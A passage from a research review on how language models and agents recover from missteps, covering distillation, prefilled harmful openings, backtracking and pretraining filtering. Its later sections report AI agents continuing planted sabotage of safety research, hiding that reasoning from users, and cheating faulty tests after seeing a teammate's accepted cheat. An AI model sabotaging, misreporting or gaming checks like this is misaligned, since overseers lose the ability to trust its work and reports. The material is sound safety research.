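| 961 corrected runs and 2,000 full expert runs | 40.0% |
| As above, without removing repetitive runs | 36.4% |
| As above, but training on the student's part too | 31.8% |

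The second and fourth rows give the fairest comparison because they use almost the same number of runs. When corrected runs replaced about a third of the expert's full runs, the model solved 20 more problems. Lauffer and colleagues also found that late takeovers taught slightly more than early ones, a difference of eight problems.

Nearly all of the benefit disappeared when the student also trained on its own part of each run. Training on that part treats the student's mistakes as correct actions, as does training on recordings of a clumsy demonstrator. Runs that passed the tests could also be bad examples, since some succeeded after reading files over and over. Fewer than 4% of runs were repetitive enough to remove, but leaving them in lowered performance by 3.6 points. For a student with seven billion parameters, keeping the repetitive runs was also harmful, but training on the student's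 part made no difference.

It is less clear that the student learned to recover. The researchers used GPT-5 to sort the failed runs by cause. Among runs that never produced a fix, the share that ended in a loop fell from 58.0% to 53.7% in the best model, but training on full expert runs alone had lowered it to 50.0%. The method also discards runs that failed the tests, which removes the situations from which even the expert could not recover.

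### When the expert makes mistakes

Foster and colleagues proved that plain cloning doesn't necessarily need more demonstrations as the horizon grows, yet on-policy training often does better. This may sometimes be because the student is too small to match its teacher, but on-policy distillation also helps when the two have the same architecture.

*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, from June 2026, offers another explanation, which is that the teacher makes random mistakes. At each step, a noisy expert follows a good policy π* with probability 1−η and otherwise takes an action from some other distribution ν:

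noisy expert = (1−η)π* + ην

The learner gets data only from the noisy expert but has to do as well as π*. Unlike DART's noise, the expert's mistakes are in the recorded actions.

If the learner has only recordings, the number it needs can grow in proportion to

(1−η)^−(T+2)

where T is the number of steps. With one mistake in 100 steps, this factor is about 2.8 for a task of 100 steps and about 24,000 for one of 1,000. The proof shows that for some tasks no method that relies on recordings can avoid this exponential growth, even when it knows η and ν.

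On a task where a single mistake leads permanently off the correct path, a recording is useful for learning a late step only if it contains no earlier mistakes. At an error rate of 1% per step, only about one recording in 23,000 gets through 1,000 steps without a mistake. The rest contain no information about the last steps of the correct path.

A learner that acts for itself can stay on the path and ask the noisy expert what to do at each point. Each reply has a 1% chance of being wrong, but the mistakes no longer accumulate, and a majority vote over a few replies can correct an occasional wrong one. In general, the number of rounds grows at most with T², rather than exponentially. If π* always takes the same action in a given state and the noise doesn't favour any one wrong action too much, the number of rounds doesn't depend on T. Under these conditions, noise raises the number of rounds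 in the example by about 2%.

These lower bounds, like the others, describe worst cases. Recordings that contain mistakes can still be useful when the mistakes are easy to undo. The exponential factor matters only when the expert is likely to make at least one mistake in a run, so it has little relevance to short answers or very reliable experts.

The paper also tests a variant of on-policy distillation called NAIL, in which the student always writes its most probable token, as it would in use, instead of sampling at random. The first task was to add 31 numbers and give the remainder after dividing by seven. A program corrupted the expert's tokens with a probability of 20%, and after the first error it corrupted everything. Cloning and standard on-policy distillation learned nothing from more than a million interactions with this expert, while NAIL reached perfect accuracy. Cloning learned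 fastest when the expert made no errors.

On the second task, a set of school maths problems, the noisy teacher chose its tokens so randomly that it solved none, and only one version of NAIL learned anything from it. Standard on-policy distillation therefore does not always work with a noisy teacher, even though the theory supports the idea behind it.

### When the teacher gets lost too

The theorem assumes that the expert is equally reliable in every state. A human driver who takes the wheel of a badly placed car can usually see where the road is, but a language model acting as the teacher has to continue text that includes the student's mistake. Several papers from 2026 find that teacher models become less reliable on prefixes they would never have generated themselves.

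*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) measures this by having the teacher complete the student's answers from various points. On problems that the teacher could usually solve, its success rate fell from 82% to 29% along wrong answers. It did not fall in the same way along right answers, so length alone did not cause the drop. About a third of all training tokens came at points from which the teacher succeeded less than 20% of the time. These results measure the harm only indirectly, because a teacher that can't finish the problem might still score the next token sensibly.

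*On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tests this more directly, using a student with 0.6 billion parameters and a teacher with 4 billion. Scoring only the first 30% of each answer taught the student about as much as scoring all of it, while scoring only the last 30% taught it almost nothing. If recovery from earlier mistakes happens mostly late in an answer, standard on-policy distillation teaches little of it.

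According to *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026), the teacher's probabilities split after a wrong step between carrying on consistently and turning back. Suppose the teacher gives 70% to carrying on and 30% to turning back, while the student gives 99.9% and 0.1%. The reverse KL divergence is

0.999 × ln(0.999/0.7) + 0.001 × ln(0.001/0.3) ≈ 0.35

Weighting by the teacher's probabilities instead gives the forward KL divergence:

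0.7 × ln(0.7/0.999) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.001) ≈ 1.46

The missing correction has little effect on the reverse version, because the student almost never writes one, but it dominates the forward version. *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* treats this dominance as a problem because it forces the student towards text very unlike its own. But turning back is also the behaviour that the student lacks. The paper adds that in a repetition loop, the teacher tends to predict, as the student does, that the loop will continue, so it gives no useful signal.

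Training can even make a student worse. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) describes an already capable student that trained only on problems it was getting wrong. Its divergence from the teacher fell, which would normally indicate progress, but its accuracy on new problems fell too. According to the paper, a teacher reading a wrong prefix can't correct the step that made it wrong, and may reinforce what follows. Training on the reference solutions didn't solve the problem, and a further round of on-policy training only returned accuracy to its starting level.

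Many proposed remedies keep the teacher away from bad prefixes. *Pass the Baton* (2026) lists methods that cut answers off at a fixed length, have the teacher rewrite them, or mix the two models' tokens. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) uses the whole answer when the student succeeds but only the beginning when it fails. *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* gives later tokens less weight as the two models' predictions diverge, which raised one student's final score on the 2025 AIME from 48.0% to 49.7%. These methods remove misleading scores, but they also discard the part of the answer where a correction would have to appear, so they mostly teach the student to avoid mistakes.

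Other methods try to keep the correction. *Meet Students Where They Are* (2026) trains the teacher by reinforcement learning to solve problems from prefixes the student has written, then has it score the student. *DTDD* (2026) hands the answer to the teacher when the two models diverge, much as Lauffer and colleagues do with coding agents. The student learns from token scores before the handover and copies the teacher's text after it. This made training steadier without reducing accuracy. It tends to help when the teacher can recover from the student's prefixes and the student can learn from how the teacher recovers.

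Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Backtracking When It Strays*, get round the teacher's difficulty by going back to a point before the mistake:

1. The student writes its reasoning, and the teacher calculates how likely each step is.
2. If a step is too unlikely, the program looks back for the sharpest drop in likelihood and returns to the text before it.
3. The teacher continues from there, where nothing has yet gone wrong.
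4. The program places this continuation after the student's mistake, with a phrase in between that marks the change of direction.

Each training example is then a correction trace containing a mistake the student made and a correction the teacher wrote without being misled by it. Fine-tuning on these examples improved reasoning scores by about 3% on average. If the student changes a lot during training, the examples will go out of date, as Kumar and colleagues' fixed set did.

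Students may get some of the benefit without training on their own text. In *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation*, Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues (2026) trained students only on prefixes written by the teacher, but mixed two kinds of target, the teacher's full list of probabilities for the next token and the single token it chose. The single token matters most where one error, such as a plus sign that should be a minus, ruins everything after it, while the full list works better where many words would be acceptable.

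Across seven pairs of models, this mixture beat the on-policy baselines with about a tenth of the training compute. The students matched the teacher less closely on the teacher's prefixes, but the reduction in exposure bias more than made up for this. They improved without training on any of their own mistakes. They probably made fewer of the mistakes that lead to unfamiliar text, which would reduce the need for recovery without teaching it.

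## Do models trained on cautious behaviour recover after a misstep?

A safety-trained language model asked how to break into a house will usually decline in its first sentence. Developers teach this partly with examples of immediate refusals. Like recordings of a careful driver, these examples show how to stay out of trouble, but not how to stop halfway through an answer that has already begun to give the instructions.

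An answer can begin badly because sampling picked an unlikely first word or because an unusual request got past the model's caution. Anyone who runs an open model can also write the first words of its reply, which researchers call prefilling.

### Safety in the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured where in an answer safety training has its effect. They compared the safety-trained versions of two small models, Llama-2 and Gemma, with the base versions that had only been through pretraining. They collected harmful answers to 330 harmful requests and ran both versions through each answer one token at a time. At the k-th token they computed

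D_k = KL(trained model's next-token probabilities ‖ base model's)

where both models had read the request and the first k−1 tokens of the harmful answer. For both models, this divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the trained model predicted the rest of it much as the base model did.

An extreme case shows why that can look safe. The probability of a harmful answer is

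P(first token) × P(the rest | first token)

Training can stop a model from making missteps without teaching it to recover from them. The chance that it makes a misstep and fails to recover is then zero, even if it would fail to recover every time it was placed after one. A test in which the model always writes its own opening would not reveal this problem.

The safety-trained Llama-2 began its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases. Qi and colleagues then started the base models' replies with a refusal and let the models continue. The base Llama-2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests without this opening, and to 2.1% when its reply began with "I apologize, but I cannot". For the base Gemma, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. The base models had already learned from human text that a refusal usually continues as a refusal, so safety training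 could achieve most of its effect by changing how replies begin.

Qi and colleagues suggest why both common kinds of training stop at the opening of an answer. People who write example answers don't naturally begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and this on-policy training corrects only the mistakes the model makes. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a bad opening and so isn't penalized for what it would write after one.

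A robot's loss in use is averaged over the states it reaches by itself, so a state it reaches once in a million runs adds little. Such an average can't establish that a language model is safe, because a person who wants a harmful answer can put the model in the rare state every time.

### Answers that begin badly and turn back

Qi and colleagues tested the remedy directly. They built 256 examples from a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. In half of the training draws, the refusal came at once. In the other half, it came after the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer, often in mid-sentence. The training loss covered only the refusal,

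−ln π(refusal | request, first k tokens of the harmful answer)

so, as with noise injection, the model never learned to produce the bad part itself. The researchers also mixed in ordinary requests with the model's own original answers to preserve its other behaviour.

The table shows how often Llama-2 went on to give a harmful answer, in per cent, when the researchers supplied the beginning of one.

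| Harmful tokens supplied | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 51.5 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 56.1 | 3.4 |
| 40 | 57.0 | 4.5 |

The model also became more resistant to two kinds of attack that don't write any part of its response. On a general test of usefulness, its win rate against an older model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

This is direct evidence from a language model that a lack of recovery examples was a large part of the problem. But this recovery was unusually easy to learn, because "I cannot fulfill your request" fits after any harmful opening, whereas a driver has to steer differently from every position on the road. The supplied openings were also no longer than those in training, and further fine-tuning on harmful examples could still undo the change.

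*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares training in stages with standard preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. Between the 20th and the 100th token of unsafe answers, staged training suppressed the unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard training did, averaged over three models. The paper attributes better resistance to prefilled openings to this stronger suppression.

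Models may also detect harm without acting on it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that the further a harmful answer went, the more clearly its harmfulness showed in the model's internal activity. This signal was strong only when a program inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and read the activity there, and it was much weaker at the tokens of the answer itself. As with Tsui's "Wait", the model had an ability that it did not use while writing.

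### Taking the words back

If a model begins a harmful answer and then refuses partway through, the user can still see the harmful opening. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) trained models to retract that opening by writing a special reset token. The program then discards everything before the token and shows the user only what follows. The model can still read the discarded text, which may help it write a safer answer.

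The training had two stages. First, the models imitated examples in which an unsafe opening led to a reset and then a safe answer. A safety classifier checked that each opening was already unsafe, so that the models would not learn to retract for no reason. Then came preference training on two kinds of pair:

- after an unsafe opening, a reset and a safe answer beat carrying on
- after a safe opening, carrying on beat a reset and an unsafe answer

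Both answers in a pair share the same opening, so its probability cancels out of the comparison. The second stage therefore doesn't directly reward the model for starting badly so that it can retract.

The researchers tested two models on 1,033 prompts, most of them requests for something harmful. The table gives percentages of all answers.

| Training | Llama-3-8B unsafe | Llama-3-8B retracted | Gemma-2-2B unsafe | Gemma-2-2B retracted |
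|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, no retractions | 5.3 | – | 10.6 | – |
| Imitation with retractions | 4.8 | 0.2 | 9.0 | 2.4 |
| Imitation and preferences, no retractions | 5.2 | – | 10.8 | – |
| Imitation and preferences with retractions | 1.5 | 49.9 | 6.1 | 60.6 |

Training the models to imitate retractions barely taught them to retract. Preference training did teach them, perhaps because it compared retracting with continuing from the same point. Qi and colleagues got a large effect from imitation alone, but their starting model already refused most harmful requests, and it had to recover from unsafe openings that the researchers supplied. In this study, the models started as base models and had to retract unsafe openings they had written themselves. The unsafe openings in their training data came from an existing dataset, so they may not have resembled the models' own. Kumar and colleagues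 had the same problem when training models to correct maths mistakes.

Llama retracted half of its answers, but only about one in 20 would have been unsafe without retraction. Many of the discarded openings must therefore have been harmless. Users waited about a second longer for the first useful word on these prompts. The models almost never retracted on ordinary tasks.

Retraction may not explain the whole gain. When Zhang and colleagues made the reset token far less likely, Llama's rate of unsafe answers only doubled, to about 3%, still well below the 5.2% baseline. If the setting blocked nearly all resets, more than half of the improvement had another cause, such as better openings.

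*Backtracking for Safety* (2025) lets the model go back to any point in an answer and replace only the bad passage, so that one faulty sentence doesn't mean discarding several pages. The model has to rewrite the passage, which takes time. Its successor, *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026), has the model name the kind of violation and state how far to go back, without requiring that rewrite. Operators can adjust how readily the model does this for each kind of violation.

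All of these methods need a program that can hold text back before anyone acts on it. They work better in a chat window than in an agent, which may have sent an email or deleted a file before it generates a correction.

### Should pretraining leave harmful text out?

Developers often remove harmful text before pretraining, on the theory that a model can't reproduce what it wasn't trained on. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering sexual content and personal data out of the training text, then giving the model separate safety training. But filtering may also remove examples of people recognising harmful material and rejecting it.

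*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with small models of one billion parameters. The researchers kept the amount of clean web text constant and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, up to a quarter of the total. They then tried several ways of making each model less toxic, including steering, which shifts the model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxic language. The table gives toxicity on one of the two test sets, on a scale from 0 to 100.

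| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

The model trained with 4chan posts was more toxic at first but less toxic after every treatment. With steering, the benefit peaked at about 10% 4chan data. Li and colleagues also found that simple classifiers could detect toxicity more accurately from this model's internal activity. They argue that a model is easier to steer away from toxicity when it represents toxicity more clearly.

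In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) changed the pretraining text of larger models, with 1.7 billion parameters. All the models then received the same safety training and afterwards refused nearly every harmful request. Differences appeared only after the models were fine-tuned again on harmless school maths, a step that often weakens safety training.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests answered |
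|---|---|
| Everything | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| With harmful text rewritten to explain its risks | 33.6% |
| With refusals added | 25.1% |
| With lessons on why the material is harmful | 20.0% |

Training only on the safest text made the models slightly worse. Maini and colleagues think this is because the models weren't trained on unsafe material and so never learned how to respond to it. This filtering also discards a lot of harmless knowledge, so the five-point rise is weaker evidence than the larger falls that followed additions to the training data.

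The added refusals are polite and immediate, so they too show how to start well. Another technique comes closer to teaching a model to detect trouble partway through a response. The researchers inserted a warning token throughout harmful passages in pretraining. In use, the program compares several continuations at each step and drops the half most likely to lead to that token. This lowered the rate to 8.4%, compared with about 30% when the token was introduced only in fine-tuning.

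The case for filtering is stronger when the aim is to keep knowledge out of a model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the training data and trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models did poorly on questions about the subject but kept their other abilities. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning meant to restore the knowledge, whereas safeguards added after pretraining had rarely lasted more than a few dozen steps. But the filtered models could still use the information when someone supplied it in the prompt.

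O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the two sides are studying different things. Precise facts appear in a small share of documents, and a model that isn't trained on those documents doesn't learn the facts. Toxicity, or a tendency to comply with harmful requests, requires no precise knowledge, so a model can pick it up from almost anywhere in its training data. They call this speculation, but it fits their test of the models by Maini and colleagues, in which filtering did not consistently protect against harmful fine-tuning.

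*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) supports the distinction. It removed medical knowledge from pretraining as a test case and then trained the models to refuse medical questions. Removing individual tokens made this refusal training work better, but removing whole documents made it work worse. According to the paper, removing tokens helps because the model then only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Toxic language is harder to separate because it uses words the model has read in harmless contexts.

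Developers can also add good examples without settling the dispute. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds synthetic documents to the training text and reports better-aligned models with little loss of general ability. The method doesn't obviously require filtering the rest of the text.

None of these experiments isolates text in which a writer goes wrong and then corrects course. A model can learn from forum abuse what toxicity looks like, but probably few of the writers stop and take back what they said. The experiments support the narrower claim that exposure helps a model recognise toxic language, which it would have to do before it could stop producing it.

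### Agents placed partway through misconduct

Recognising a misstep does not always stop a model from making it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Analyses of its internal activity indicate that it is aware at the time that these actions cross a line.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes the most direct test of whether agents stop a sabotage attempt that is already under way. The institute set up 297 scenarios in which a model works as a research agent inside an AI company. In the first version, the model starts the task itself. In the second, another model has written the beginning of a sabotage attempt, including the reasoning behind it, and the tested model is given this as its own history.

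| Model | Sabotage when starting afresh | Continued a sabotage attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | none found | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | none found | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | none found | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | none found | 0% |

Three of the four models behaved worse in the middle of misconduct than at the start of a task, as the comparison with careful drivers would predict. But the effect was small and Opus 4.7 did not show it, so a model that behaves well at the start won't necessarily behave badly later. Even a model that doesn't continue the sabotage may not repair the damage or tell anyone about it.

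When Mythos Preview did continue, its reasoning and what it told the user disagreed in 65% of the cases where the inherited history contained reasoning about sabotage. For Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, the figure was 5% to 8%. The UK AI Security Institute does not know why. It also warns that all four models could tell its scenarios from real use when asked, and may have behaved better because of it.

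The planted history also makes the results harder to interpret, because a model that knows somebody else wrote the bad beginning may stop for that reason and still carry on after a misstep of its own. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) ran a similar continuation test and then asked each model whether it had written the earlier turns. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly denied writing them in 88% of cases. But the test had no genuine examples of serious misconduct by the model for comparison, so the 88% may partly reflect a habit of denying bad behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 also denied writing most of its own successful work on ordinary programming tasks.

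To avoid that problem, Wang and colleagues also tested harmless preferences. For example, if a model consistently preferred independent games to big-budget ones, they planted reasoning in its reply that favoured big-budget games. Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference about half the time, often without noting anything odd. When asked directly, it identified the planted text only about a third of the time, but it never mistook its own text for planted text. It returned mainly because the planted text conflicted with its preference, whereas an unfamiliar style mainly helped it detect the planting. So a model with a firm habit can return to it from an unfamiliar state, at least when nothing is at stake.

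A model can behave better overall without getting better at recovering from missteps. Claude Sonnet 5 did better than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures of alignment but was slightly easier to lead astray with prefilled text, according to Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 5.

### When a teammate makes the misstep

Agents increasingly read each other's work, so a bad example in an agent's history may come from another agent. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one visible test required a wrong answer. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. A cheating agent broke the instructions by writing code to pass the faulty test.

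When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' earlier code, labelled to show whether the automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat there, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

This is closer to learning from a bad demonstration than to failing to recover from one's own error, because the agents had done nothing wrong when they read the record. Vaid suggests that agents may take the label as permission, and that the code shows them a method that works. Both probably contribute. When an audit note reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. When an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents that saw a cheat still cheated.

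Vaid came closer to testing an agent's own misstep by showing agents the same accepted cheat, presented either as a teammate's work or as their own earlier attempt. All 84 agents copied the cheat when it was presented as a teammate's, and 72 of 84 did when it was presented as their own. Errors in a model's own history can lead to more errors, but these agents followed a teammate's example more often. The cheat was planted in both cases, so the experiment doesn't show how agents would treat one they had written themselves.

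The models also differed greatly. GPT-5.6 Luna, which most of the experiments used, and the other OpenAI models cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat, so a bad example in the history does not always lead a model to cheat.

Vaid also tested whether cheating carries over to a later problem. Agents first worked on a problem whose record showed a teammate's accepted cheat, then continued in the same conversation to a second problem with an empty record. On the second problem, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. By then the conversation usually contained the agent's own cheat as well as the teammate's, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%.
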